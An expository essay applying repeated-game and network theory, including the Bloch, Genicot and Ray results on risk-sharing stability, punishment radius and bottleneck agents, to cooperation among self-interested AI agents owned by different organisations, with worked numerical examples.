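# Cooperation among self-interested AI agents on networks: network structure, information sharing and reputation

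## Why cooperation needs a future, and what a network adds

Research on cooperation in networks studies self-interested agents that deal with only some of the others around them and have no outside authority to enforce their promises. They may still help one another if refusing today means losing help later. Economists developed this theory for people and firms. *Repeated Games and Networks* (Nava, 2015) surveys it and gives as examples neighbourhood shops with overlapping customers and informal loans among relatives and friends. AI agents, software systems that plan, use tools and spend money for an owner, face the same problem when they deal with agents that belong to someone else.

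Suppose a hospital, a university laboratory, a freight company and an insurer each run such an agent. The freight company has idle processors at night, the laboratory has a licence for a large dataset, the hospital has a good tool for reading scanned forms, and the insurer has a forecasting service with spare capacity. Now and then one agent needs what another has, and the receiver gains more from the favour than the giver loses. Nobody would draft a contract for an hour of processor time or go to court over it. When the laboratory's agent asks the freight company's agent for that hour, the only selfish reason to agree is that the freight company will want something itself some day.

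Agents have begun to deal with one another on roughly these terms. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software buy data, computation and other services automatically. At an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, agents spent more than $1,000 on coffee, merchandise and one another's services, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). The law has not yet adapted. People and firms can sue and be sued because the state registers who they are, but AI agents have no such system of identity and registration, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists arbitrators and cancellation periods among the remedies for high-value deals, though these work only at human speed.

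Payment doesn't remove the difficulty, since one side usually has to act first. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which 25 language-model agents hire one another. The seller is guaranteed half the agreed price, and the buyer decides whether to pay the rest after inspecting the work. The buyer already has the work by then, so it gains by keeping the other half if it will never again meet this seller or anyone who has heard from this seller.

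### Two agents that meet every period

The donation game is the simplest model of a favour. Each of two agents chooses whether to give up $c$ so that the other receives a larger benefit $b$. If both give, each ends up with $b - c$. If neither gives, each gets nothing. If only one gives, the giver loses $c$ and the other gains $b$. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the four possible payoffs are 2, 0, −1 and 3. Refusing saves an agent $c$ whatever its partner does, so in a single round two self-interested agents both refuse, and each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had given.

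Cooperation needs a future with no known end, so a fixed number of rounds doesn't help. In the last round, neither agent has anything to lose by refusing to help, so both refuse. Helping in the second-to-last round therefore gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. If an agent values next month's gains at 95% of today's and sees a 10% chance that its partner's owner will switch the partner off by then, its discount factor is $0.95 \times 0.9$, or about 0.86.

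Now let both agents follow a simple plan: help in every period as long as both have always helped, and otherwise never help again. An agent that sticks to the plan earns $b - c$ now and in every later period, which adds up to $(b - c)/(1 - \delta)$. An agent that cheats takes $b$ once and nothing afterwards. Sticking to the plan is at least as good when

$$\frac{b - c}{1 - \delta} \ge b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

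For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the threshold $c/b$ is one third. No other punishment would lower it. An agent can always secure zero by refusing every time, so permanent refusal is the worst its partner can do to it. Below $c/b$, no threat will keep both agents helping in every period. Above $c/b$, cooperation can last but is not guaranteed, because two agents that each expect the other to refuse have no reason to start helping.

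### Favours that come one at a time

Agents rarely need each other's help in the same period. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies people who need favours from one another so seldom that no pair could sustain the exchange by itself. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) presents a simplified version of the model, in which an agent that refuses a favour loses that relationship for good.

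Let at most one request arise per period. An agent gets a request from a given partner with probability $p$, and with the same probability it is the one that needs something from that partner. In an average period the relationship therefore brings it $p(b - c)$. Counted from next period onwards, that is worth

$$\frac{\delta p (b - c)}{1 - \delta}.$$

An agent with a request in front of it compares this future with the cost $c$ of helping now. If a refusal would end $m$ relationships of the same kind, it helps when

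$$c \le m \, \frac{\delta p (b - c)}{1 - \delta}.$$

Suppose $b = 3$, $c = 1$, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.9$. A partner asks for a favour about once in 20 periods. After discounting, the agent can expect the equivalent of 0.45 future favours in each direction. Receiving one favour and giving one yields a net gain of 2, so the relationship is worth 0.9, which is less than the favour's cost of 1. If refusing would end only this relationship, the agent refuses, its partner foresees this, and the exchange never starts. If refusing would end two relationships, the right side is 1.8, and the agent helps.

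Solving the same condition for the discount factor gives $\delta \ge c / (c + mp(b - c))$. With $p = 1$ and $m = 1$ this is $c/b$ again, the threshold for two agents that meet every period. In the example, the threshold is about 0.91 for one relationship and 0.83 for two, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 meets the condition with two relationships but not with one.

Economists call enforcement bilateral when only the cheated partner punishes the cheat, so $m$ is 1. Under community enforcement, agents who were not cheated also punish, and $m$ can be 2 or more. Nava credits Kandori and Ellison, writing in the early 1990s, with the first proofs that collective punishment can sustain cooperation where bilateral punishment fails.

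The example is close to the threshold. If requests came once in 18 periods instead of once in 20, a single relationship would be worth exactly 1 and the pair would need nobody else. Nava reports that network structure usually makes no difference to whether agents can enforce cooperation once they interact often enough. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) expects agents to transact at speeds beyond direct human oversight, but faster processing doesn't mean that agents need each other's help more often. If an agent counts time in seconds rather than days, its discount factor per period rises, but the chance of a request in any one period falls, so the product in the formula hardly changes. Whether two agents can sustain cooperation alone depends on how many favours they are likely to exchange before the relationship ends. Agents that exchange small queries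 all day can probably do so, and the network matters for favours that are burdensome to provide and seldom needed.

The formula also treats $p$ as fixed for each partner, but it sometimes varies. *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2024) studies agents that can take the same request to any of several partners, so the network determines how often each pair interacts. In that case, extra partners add to what an agent can lose only if they bring extra favours. Suppose an agent needs 0.1 favours per period in total, and its partners ask in the same proportion. With one partner, $p$ is 0.1 and the relationship is worth 1.8, which is enough on its own to make the agent help. If the same favours are spread over four partners, each relationship is worth only 0.45, and the agent will help only if it would lose at least three of them by refusing.

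### Why the timing matters

Tying relationships together doesn't always strengthen cooperation. Suppose an agent plays the every-period donation game with $k$ partners at once, and all of them drop it if it cheats any of them. If it cheats at all, it does best to cheat everyone in the same period, since it will lose them all anyway. It then saves $kc$ and loses $k\delta(b - c)/(1 - \delta)$ in future payoffs. The $k$ cancels, so the condition for cooperation is again $\delta \ge c/b$. With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.3$, cheating is the better choice whether the agent has one partner, where it saves 1 and gives up about 0.86, or ten, where it saves 10 and gives up about 8.6.

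The same puzzle arises for firms that compete in several markets and might collude in all of them. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) sets out when contact in several markets makes collusion easier. If firms and markets are identical and a firm's total profit is the sum of its profits in each market, this contact makes no difference, for the reason just given.

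Differences between the games can change that. Suppose that an agent has a discount factor of 0.6 and two partners. A favour brings the receiver 3 in both relationships, but the giver loses 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Cooperation needs a discount factor of at least one third in the first relationship and two thirds in the second, so by itself the first would hold easily and the second would fail. If cheating either partner means losing both, cheating both saves the agent 3 today but loses it 4.5 in future gains, so both relationships hold. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* describes another exception, in which firms value additional profit less the more they already earn, for instance because of taxes or the way they pay their managers. The profit from cheating in every market at once is then worth less to a firm than its parts would be separately, so contact in several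 markets always helps collusion.

When favours are requested one at a time, linking works even if the games are identical. An agent that refuses a request saves only one $c$ but puts all $m$ relationships at risk. It cannot save a second $c$, because the second partner will have broken off before asking for anything. This assumes that the second partner has heard about the refusal. If news is slow, the agent may be able to refuse several partners in turn before any of them reacts, which brings its position closer to that of an agent that cheats everyone at once.

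### Drawing the network

The number of relationships a refusal puts at risk depends on who knows whom, which a drawing can show. The four agents sit at the corners of a square, lettered clockwise from the top left: A for the hospital, B for the laboratory, C for the freight company and D for the insurer. A line between two corners is a link, meaning those two agents can deal directly with each other. The whole drawing is a network, or in mathematics a graph. Four agents can form at most six links, the four sides and the two diagonals. Density is the share of possible links that exist.

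With only the sides AB, BC and CD, the network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two agents. Its density is one half. Adding the fourth side, DA, makes it a cycle, or closed loop, and raises the density to two thirds. Adding both diagonals makes the network complete, meaning that every pair of agents has a link, and the density is then 1.

Density doesn't measure whether an agent's partners are linked to each other. Clustering does, as the share of pairs of an agent's partners that are linked. Adding D to the triangle of A, B and C, with a link only to A, gives a graph with four links, as many as the square has. B's clustering is 0 in the square, where no agent's partners are linked to each other, and 1 in the new graph, where its partners A and C are linked.

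Suppose B refuses a favour to A, and news travels only along links. In the tree, A has no other partner to tell, and any report to C would have to pass through B. B loses only its relationship with A, so cooperation in a tree depends on links that are worth keeping for their own sake. In the square, A can tell D, who can tell B's other partner, C, but the news takes two steps to arrive. In the triangle, A tells C directly. In the complete graph, A tells both C and D, and B could lose three relationships worth 2.7 in total. Which of these networks last also depends on what happens to the other links once one is gone.

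### Who deals, who learns, who acts

The example treats three things as the same, though they can differ in practice. One is who can deal with whom, which Nava calls the interaction network. Owners may restrict this network, for example when a hospital lets its agent trade only with approved partners.

Cooperation also depends on who learns of cheating. Under private monitoring, agents see what happens in their own dealings and learn about other dealings only through reports or a common record. Nava cites the economic historian Greif, who found that medieval Maghribi traders could enforce their agreements only where a close-knit community passed the news around. Most models in the survey assume that agents observe exactly those they deal with, but through a public record, agents with no link to either party can learn of cheating too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004,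 a protocol with a registry of feedback on AI agents that anyone can consult. Such a registry could in principle put all of a cheat's relationships at stake, even in a tree network, provided that the entries are true and the cheat can't return under a new name.

The last is who acts on what they learn. When B refuses A, C loses nothing. To punish B, C must give up whatever B would still have done for it, so it may prefer to ignore what it heard. C must also be able to refuse B without refusing everyone. Nava describes games in which an agent has to treat all its partners alike. In these games, an agent with many good relationships would rather let a single cheat go unpunished than ruin the others.

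## How far news travels and which networks hold together

An agent that cheats one partner may lose almost nothing if another partner, one that hasn't heard, still connects it to everyone else. In *Informal Insurance in Social Networks*, Bloch, Genicot and Ray (2005) worked out which networks survive this problem. They had in mind villagers who help each other through bad harvests because they have no bank or insurer. Their main result is that networks with very few or very many links tend to last, while those in between are at risk. The journal version (Bloch, Genicot and Ray, 2008) keeps this result.

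### Sharing luck between pairs

In the model, every agent receives a random income in each period. An extra unit is worth more to an agent the less it has, so all of them would like to even out good and bad periods. They can't save or borrow from an outside lender. Spare processor hours fit this description, since nobody can store an unused hour. Suppose the agents of the hospital (A), the laboratory (B), the freight company (C) and the insurer (D) each have spare hours that vary from night to night, and they cover each other's shortages.

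Linked agents help each other in pairs. Each pair follows a norm, a rule that sets how much each agent consumes given both agents' incomes and their transfers to and from others. Under the simplest norm, equal sharing, the two add up everything they have after transfers with third parties and split it in half. Agents can make transfers only to those they are linked to. The links exist for reasons outside the model, such as kinship, and agents can cut them but not create new ones.

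Equal sharing within each pair produces equal sharing across the whole connected group. Suppose that on one night in the line A–B–C–D, A has four spare hours and the others have none. Each linked pair must end up with equal amounts, so all four must end up with one hour each. A sends three hours to B, B keeps one and sends two to C, and C keeps one and sends the last to D, even though A and D have no dealings with each other.

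Bloch and colleagues call an allocation consistent if it satisfies the norm on every link at once. Some norms permit no such allocation. For example, if three agents form a triangle and the agent further clockwise in every pair should have twice as much as the other, then going once around the triangle, each agent would need eight times what it has. The results below concern norms that aggregate third-party obligations. Under these norms, two linked agents' outside receipts and payments affect what the two consume only through their total, and consumption rises with that total. Equal sharing meets this condition, and so does a norm under which every agent keeps half of its own income and shares the rest. On the night above, the second norm would give A 2.5 hours and the others half an hour each.

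B and C can follow such a norm only if each can check what the other gave and received elsewhere. This is a strong assumption for agents that belong to competing owners. *Informal Risk Sharing with Local Information* (Ambrus, Gao and Milán, 2016) studies agents that see only their direct partners' incomes. In a line of three agents, with independent incomes that each have variance $\sigma^2$, equal sharing among all three reduces the total variance of consumption from $3\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2$. If each transfer can depend only on the incomes of the two agents making it, the best possible total is $\frac{4}{3}\sigma^2$, and the agent in the middle bears the most risk. Local information still allows most of the risk reduction in this example, but a crude local rule can do much worse. In the simulations in *Collaborative Insurance Sustainability and Network Structure* (2021), sharing losses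 with all one's friends cut the standard deviation of losses from about 17.3% to 3.9% when everyone had equally many friends. When a few agents had far more friends than the rest, the same rule left agents worse off than having no insurance.

### What a cheat gains and loses

An agent that owes hours to its partners can keep them. Let $y_i$ be the income of agent $i$, $u$ its utility, and $x_{ij}$ the transfer it receives from $j$, which is negative when $i$ pays. Suppose $i$ considers cheating a set of partners $S$. It keeps its promises if

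$$u\Big(y_i + \sum_{j \notin S} x_{ij}\Big) - u\Big(y_i + \sum_{j} x_{ij}\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\big(v_i - v_i'\big).$$

The left side is the gain from keeping today's transfers. On the right, $v_i$ is the agent's expected utility per period in the current network, and $v_i'$ is its expected utility per period in the network that remains after the punishment. A network is stable if this inequality holds for every agent, every combination of incomes and every set of partners the agent might cheat.

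Suppose each agent's income is 1 or 0 with equal probability and its utility from consuming $c$ is $u(c) = 2\sqrt{c}$, a case that Bloch and colleagues use for three agents. An agent on its own has an average utility of 1.00 per period. In a group that shares equally, the average is 1.21 with two members, 1.30 with three and 1.34 with four. In a group of two, if one agent has one unit and its partner has none, the first agent gains 0.59 in utility by keeping the half it owes, then loses an average of 0.21 in every later period. It shares if its discount factor is at least about 0.74.

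Larger groups offer better insurance, but each additional member adds less, so an agent that would lose only one member of its group must be far more patient to keep sharing. In the line A–B–C–D, suppose A has nothing and the others have one unit each. B then owes A 0.75. If B keeps it, B gains 0.72 and loses only A from its group, which lowers B's payoff by 0.04 per period. B makes the transfer only if its discount factor is at least about 0.94.

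Bloch and colleagues therefore begin with very patient agents, whose discount factors are close to 1. For them, any lasting loss outweighs any gain from a single period, so it matters only whether cheating lowers their future utility at all. When agents are less patient, bottlenecks become a separate problem. A bottleneck is an agent that handles so many of other agents' transfers that it gains a lot by keeping them.

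The inequality also assumes that cheating doesn't stop other agents from meeting their commitments. On the night when A has all four hours, B might keep the three that A sends. C then has nothing to pass on to D. If D can't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that has nothing to give, it may cut its link with C, which did nothing wrong. Bloch and colleagues don't model these knock-on defaults, and they contrast this with models of banks, in which one failure can bring down others. The omission matters for software agents that resell each other's services, because one agent's default can cause others along the chain of suppliers.

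They also assume that when an agent won't make the transfer that equal sharing requires, the link breaks and the norm stays the same. Agents could instead agree on smaller transfers that each link can support, as they do in *Consumption Risk-sharing in Social Networks*. In that model, a weak link limits how much agents share, and more connections to the rest of the community improve insurance. *Optimal Risk-Sharing Rules in Network-based Decentralized Insurance* (2026) looks for rules that minimise the total variance of losses when only friends share risk, and leaves individual members' incentives to future work.

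### Who cuts off the cheat

Bloch and colleagues let the punishment for cheating depend on how far the news travels, whereas economists who study insurance in groups usually assume that the whole group excludes a cheat. Under level-$q$ punishment, everyone within $q$ links of the victim, by a path that avoids the cheat, cuts any link with the cheat. With $q = 0$, only the victim does so, which is bilateral enforcement. With $q = 1$, the victim tells its partners, and those linked to the cheat also cut it off. With $q = 2$, the victim's partners tell their own partners, who do the same.

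A higher $q$ makes no difference in a tree, where news could reach the cheat's other partners only through the cheat.

Bloch and colleagues take $q$ as given, but they explain why agents might pass news on and act on it. Suppose C hears that B cheated A, and B expects C to have heard. B then expects no more help from C, so it stops helping C. C now loses nothing by cutting its link with B, and whoever told C lost nothing by doing so. These expectations are self-fulfilling, but so are others. Bloch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be equilibria in which victims resume dealings with the cheat or fail to pass on the news, and they choose to study the harshest punishment available. They also assume that victims report truthfully.

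Two very different models support the idea that wider punishment helps. Vilaça and Rodrigues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game*, study computers that are supposed to forward each other's messages but could save effort by not doing so. When every computer learns what the others did, punishment by the victim alone is ineffective, while punishment by everyone sustains cooperation over nearly the widest possible range of benefit-to-cost ratios. *Post-Disaster Resource Redistribution and Cooperation Evolution Based on Two-Layer Network Evolutionary Games* (2026) simulates agents that imitate one another and finds that cooperation rises with the radius of punishment and levels off at about five or six links.

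### Six networks of four agents

Four agents can form six different connected networks, which are enough to show how the links determine the outcome. Suppose that the agents are patient and share equally, and that $q = 1$.

The line A–B–C–D holds together because an agent that cheats ends up in a smaller group, with permanently worse insurance. B loses A if it cheats A, and loses both C and D if it cheats C. An agent at the end of the line loses everyone if it cheats. A star also holds together for this reason. In a star, one central agent is linked to each of the others, which have no links among themselves, and the central agent loses any partner it cheats.

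In the square, with links AB, BC, CD and DA, suppose B cheats A. A cuts its link with B and tells D, but D has no link with B to cut. C is two links from A by the path that avoids B, so it doesn't hear the news and keeps dealing with B. The remaining network is the line B–C–D–A. All four agents are still connected, so they still share equally, and on nights when A has spare hours, B receives its share of them through D and C. B has kept what it owed A and loses nothing afterwards, so the square doesn't sustain cooperation.

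The network still fails if the diagonal AC is added, because A and C can each profit by cheating. Suppose A cheats B. B tells C, and both cut their links with A. D is linked to A and C but not to B, so the news would need two steps to reach D. A therefore keeps its link with D and stays connected to the others through D. B, however, would lose all its links by cheating A, because A would tell C and both would cut their links with B.

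Adding the diagonal BD as well makes the network complete. Every other agent is then one link from any victim, so a cheat loses all its partners at once, and the network holds together.

In another network, A, B and C form a triangle and D is linked only to A. If A cheats B, B tells C, and A keeps only D. If A cheats D, it loses only D. If B or C cheats anyone, it loses both its partners. This network holds together with four links while the square fails with the same number, so density alone doesn't determine whether a network holds together.

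The table covers the same networks for other values of $q$. Clustering is the average over agents with at least two partners.

| Network | Links | Clustering | $q = 0$ | $q = 1$ | $q = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| Star | 3 | 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| Square | 4 | 0 | fails | fails | holds |
| Triangle with one agent attached | 4 | 0.78 | fails | holds | holds |
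| Square with one diagonal | 5 | 0.83 | fails | fails | holds |
| Complete graph | 6 | 1 | fails | holds | holds |

If only victims punish, trees are the only networks that hold together. In the complete graph, an agent can cheat one partner and still reach that partner through either of the other two. With $q = 2$, news can travel around the whole square, and every network holds together.

Clustering doesn't determine the outcome either. At $q = 1$, the square with one diagonal fails even though its clustering is slightly higher than that of the triangle with one agent attached.

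To exploit B in the square with one diagonal, A must know that B and D have no link. Bloch and colleagues note that a full game-theoretic treatment of their model would require every agent to know the whole network. An agent deployed by a company will often know its own partners and little about who else deals with them. If A were unsure whether B and D are linked, it might not dare to cheat, or it might cheat by mistake in a network where it would be punished. *Seeking Relationship Support* (Miller and Tan, 2021) constructs equilibria that don't depend on what agents believe about the network beyond their own neighbourhood. The result covers only links between agents that have a partner in common, and an agent that cheats in this model makes restitution to its partners instead of losing them.

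### The stability theorem

The same reasoning works for networks of any size. A network is $q$-sparse if the shortest cycle through any two adjacent links, where one exists, has at most $q + 2$ links. A tree has no cycles, so it is 0-sparse. Any two adjacent links of a complete graph belong to a triangle, so it is 1-sparse, a misleading name for a network that contains every possible link. In a ring of $n$ agents the only cycle has $n$ links, so the ring is $(n - 2)$-sparse and news must be able to travel $n - 2$ links.

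The theorem also requires the norm to be monotone, meaning that an agent's expected payoff must rise when a link to that agent brings new members into its group. Equal sharing is monotone if all agents are alike. Bloch and colleagues say they don't know the full class of norms with this property.

If a norm is monotone and aggregates third-party obligations, and the agents are patient enough (their discount factors are close enough to 1), a network is $q$-stable, meaning stable under level-$q$ punishment, if and only if it is $q$-sparse. Whether a network is $q$-sparse depends only on its links and the value of $q$. Incomes, their probabilities and the agents' exact attitude to risk affect how patient the agents must be, but not which networks are stable once they are patient enough.

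The proof depends on punishment hurting a cheat only if it splits the group. Suppose the link between two agents disappears but another path still joins them. The transfer that used to go directly can follow that path. Each agent along the way receives the extra amount and passes it on, so everyone can consume what they did before. The old allocation is still consistent with the norm, because the norm considers only the total of outside dealings, and rerouting leaves that total unchanged for every linked pair.

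Suppose $i$ cheats $j$, and let $k$ be another partner of $i$. A cycle through both links consists of $ij$, $ik$ and a path from $j$ to $k$ that avoids $i$. If that path has at most $q$ links, so that the cycle has at most $q + 2$, $k$ hears about the cheating and cuts off $i$. In a $q$-sparse network, every partner of $i$ that is connected to $j$ other than through $i$ will hear. $i$ loses all of them and is in a smaller group from then on. In a network that is not $q$-sparse, $i$ can have a partner $k$ that is on a cycle with $i$ and $j$ but doesn't hear. $i$ then keeps its link with $k$, and through $k$ it stays connected to everyone who cut it off.

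The network that remains after the punishment may be unstable. If so, Bloch and colleagues assume that the agents move to one of its largest stable subnetworks. Any connected network contains a tree that joins all its members, and trees are stable at every $q$ when agents are patient. The cheat can therefore still end up in a network that includes everyone.

This proof depends on agents being able to observe third-party transfers. Ambrus and colleagues derive a different sharing rule for agents with independent incomes who see only their partners' incomes: each agent divides its income equally among itself and its direct partners. Under this rule, every agent's consumption in the square has a variance of about $0.33\sigma^2$. If B cheats A and the network becomes the line B–C–D–A, the variance of B's consumption rises to about $0.36\sigma^2$. B is then slightly worse off in every later period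 even though it is still connected to everyone, so the argument that the square must fail no longer works. Limited information makes insurance worse but may make promises easier to enforce, because each direct partner matters more.

Patience is also essential, but more of it doesn't always help. With three agents and $q = 0$, Bloch and colleagues find that trees are the only stable networks at high discount factors, but that the complete graph can be stable at lower ones. This is because very patient agents can keep sharing in a line after one of them cheats, which makes cheating less harmful to the cheat. In the numerical example above, an agent that cheats one partner in a triangle can expect to go on sharing with both others in a line, provided the line is stable, which requires a discount factor of about 0.88 or more. Between about 0.84 and 0.88, the line isn't stable, so a cheat would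 end up in a group of two at best, and that prospect is bad enough to keep the triangle stable. Above that range, a cheat can fall back on the line, so the triangle is no longer stable.

### Density and clustering in larger networks

Bloch and colleagues tested how density affects stability in random networks of ten agents, which have at most 45 links. The program generates a network, finds the smallest $q$ for which the network is $q$-sparse and records its density, without simulating any agent's decisions. For intermediate values of $q$, the share of stable networks is high at low density, falls at intermediate density and rises again towards the complete graph. Higher values of $q$ make a larger share of networks stable.

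At the left end of this U-shaped curve, many of the networks are disconnected, because ten agents need at least nine links, a density of 0.2, to form a connected network. The network with no links is stable only because its members have no obligations to each other, and they have no insurance either. At the right end, every agent can help every other, and an agent that cheats has no one else to turn to.

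At $q = 1$, a network holds only if it consists of cliques joined at single agents. With ten agents, the densest such network other than the complete graph is a clique of nine with the tenth agent attached to one of them, which has 37 links. No network with 38 to 44 links holds. If the complete graph loses just the link between agents E and F, any of the other eight agents can cheat E and keep its link with F. Dense networks are much more robust at $q = 2$, when news travels one step further. The network without the link between E and F then holds, because E's other partners can pass the news on to F.

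Clustering is a better guide to stability than density, because an agent's partners can warn each other about that agent if they are linked. In simulations with ten agents and $q = 2$, the share of stable networks rises clearly with clustering, apart from the network with no links. The four-agent networks above show that this is only a tendency, and trees are always stable even though they have no clustering.

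The connection is stronger still in a variant where agents pass on news about a cheat only to partners who are also linked to the cheat. The news can travel any number of steps. Bloch and colleagues compare three networks of eight agents with three links each, so all have a density of 0.43. In the first, no agent's partners are linked to each other, so a victim has nobody to tell and the network fails. In the second, the agents sit in a ring and some of their partners are linked to each other. Some cheats lose all their partners, but others keep one that the news can't reach, so this network fails too. The third consists of two separate cliques of four, where every victim can reach all of the cheat's partners. It is the only one of the three that holds together, though agents in one clique can't insure those in the other.

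With four agents, this variant gives a different list of surviving networks from either $q = 1$ or $q = 2$. The square with one diagonal now holds. If A cheats B, B tells C and C tells D, since all three deal with A. The square without a diagonal fails, because A has no partner that also knows B. Under this rule, news can travel any distance through agents that deal with the cheat, but any agent that doesn't deal with the cheat stops it. Software agents might follow a similar rule if their owners let them share complaints about a supplier only with its other customers.

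### When a few links disappear

Bloch and colleagues point out that accidental damage to a dense network can set off a larger collapse. Suppose the four agents form a complete graph with $q = 1$, and the insurer forbids its agent to deal with the laboratory. This removes the link BD, though nobody has cheated, and leaves a square with one diagonal. A can now cheat B, knowing that the news will reach C but not D. B and C then cut their links with A, which leaves the line A–D–C–B. The accidental loss of one link has led to the loss of two more, leaving three of the original six.

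In the model, this does not reduce patient agents' insurance after the night on which A cheats, because a line shares as equally as a complete graph. But the group splits if any further link breaks, and agents need to be more patient to sustain the line. With the incomes and utility used above, the complete graph at $q = 1$ holds for discount factors of about 0.75 or more, because an agent that cheats loses everyone else, while the line requires about 0.94 or more. Agents with a discount factor of 0.8 could have kept all their promises in the complete graph but would break some of them in the line.

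Removing a second link can make the network hold again. If the insurer's agent also stops dealing with the freight company, D is linked only to A, and the other three still form a triangle. This is the four-link network that holds. An owner that wants to withdraw from a densely connected group may therefore do less harm by ending all but one of its relationships than by ending just one.

Agents in the model can't replace a lost link. If they could, the laboratory and the insurer might restore theirs through another channel before anyone took advantage. But if a cheat could also find new partners quickly, its future utility would be almost as high as before, and no value of $q$ would deter it. The assumption that lost links can't be replaced is probably the model's least realistic one for software agents in an open market, where finding a new supplier may take a single query.

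Agents that choose their own links may not form networks that are easy to enforce. In *Informal Insurance Networks*, agents first decide whom to link with and then share their income shocks with direct partners. The complete graph would be the most efficient network, but most agents form only about two links. If every agent had exactly two partners, they could form separate triangles or a single ring, for example. Under the rules of Bloch and colleagues, the triangles would hold with $q = 1$, but a ring of ten agents would hold only if news of cheating could travel eight links.

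## Bottlenecks and the capacity of links

Agents in the middle of a network may hold hours that others have sent through them, which can tempt them to cheat unless they are very patient. In their 2006 working paper, Bloch and colleagues isolate this effect by assuming equal sharing and full exclusion, meaning that everyone permanently cuts off an agent that cheats. All members of a group then face the same future loss from cheating, so the shape of the network affects only what a cheat gains that night. The results below come from the working paper because the abstract of the 2008 article by Bloch and colleagues doesn't mention bottlenecks and refers only to "the effect of discounting on stability".

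### Bottleneck agents

A bottleneck agent has the most to gain from keeping what it holds. Suppose that in the line A–B–C–D, A and B have one spare hour each and C and D have none. Everyone should end up with half an hour. A sends half an hour to B, which then holds 1.5 hours and owes one hour to C, which should pass half of it on to D. If B keeps everything, it has three times its share. The hub of a star is in the same position when it and one of its partners have the spare hours. Among software agents, a broker that collects money from several buyers before paying the suppliers would be a bottleneck.

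In the complete graph, A can send its half hour directly to C and B can send its half hour directly to D, so neither holds anything that belongs to someone else.

An agent can hold at most its own share plus everything that agents with more than their share owe to those with less. On the night above, this limit is 0.5 + 1, which is what B holds. Bloch and colleagues call a connected network of $m$ agents decomposable if, for every number $\gamma$ from 1 to $m - 1$, removing some or all of one agent's links can leave that agent in a group of exactly $\gamma$ members, itself included. If those $\gamma$ members are the ones with hours to spare, everything they give away must pass through that agent.

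The line is decomposable. Without the link BC, B is in a group of two, and without CD, C is in a group of three. The star is also decomposable, and so is the triangle with one agent attached, because A alone connects D to the others. The square isn't decomposable, because an agent that loses one link is still connected to everyone, and one that loses both is alone. Some trees aren't decomposable either. If three chains of two agents each meet at a seventh agent, no agent can end up in a group of exactly four.

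When agents are alike, all decomposable networks of the same size require the same discount factor, and no other connected network of that size requires a higher one. So a line and a star with the same number of agents are equally hard to sustain. Adding a link within a connected group never makes it harder to sustain, because agents can use the link to route transfers around a bottleneck or ignore it. The complete graph is therefore at least as easy to sustain as any other connected network with the same members.

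### An example with four agents

Suppose each agent has an income of 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and gets utility $2\sqrt{c}$ from consuming $c$. On its own, it averages $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ per period. In a group of four with $k$ lucky members, everyone consumes $k/4$ and gets utility $2\sqrt{k/4} = \sqrt{k}$. Weighting this by the chance of one, two, three or four lucky members gives

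$$0.4096 + 0.1536\sqrt{2} + 0.0256\sqrt{3} + 0.0016 \times 2 \approx 0.674.$$

Exclusion therefore costs an agent about 0.274 per period. If $T$ is the largest gain from cheating on any night, agents keep their promises when

$$T \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \times 0.274, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T}{T + 0.274}.$$

The table shows the most that any agent can hold and what the agent gains by keeping that amount. When all four agents are lucky or none is, no agent owes anything.

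| Lucky agents | Each agent's share | Most held, line or star | Gain | Most held, complete graph | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.27 |

In the line and the star, the largest temptation is $2\sqrt{1.5} - 2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.04$, which requires a discount factor of about 0.791. In the complete graph it is $2 - 1 = 1$, which requires about 0.785.

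The square also needs only 0.785, because its agents can always route transfers so that nobody gains more by cheating than a lone lucky agent does. The triangle with one agent attached needs 0.791. With very patient agents and news that travels one link, the ranking was reversed.

The gap is tiny with four agents but grows with the size of the group. In a line of ten, if the first four agents are lucky, the fourth holds 2.8 hours and owes 2.4 of them. The required discount factor is then about 0.832, compared with 0.765 in a complete graph of ten.

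A larger group can be harder to sustain, even when every agent can deal with every other. For the incomes in this example, Bloch and colleagues find that the required discount factor first falls and then rises as a complete graph grows. It is about 0.815 for two agents and 0.765 for ten, and it approaches 0.802 in very large groups. In a very large group, the only lucky agent has to give away almost everything it has, while each additional member barely improves the insurance.

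### When only the victim punishes

The advantage of dense networks depends on full exclusion. Suppose instead that only the victim cuts its link with the cheat, and the four agents have a discount factor of 0.95. In the complete graph, a lone lucky agent can keep the quarter of an hour it owes to C and gain about 0.41 in utility. It loses nothing later because it can still reach C through the others, so the complete graph fails to sustain cooperation.

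In the line or the star, a cheat always loses at least one member of its group. Going from four members to three lowers its average utility by about 0.058 per period. It can gain at most 0.72 by cheating only one member, on a night when that member is the only unlucky one. A discount factor of about 0.925 is enough to deter this, so both networks sustain cooperation at 0.95.

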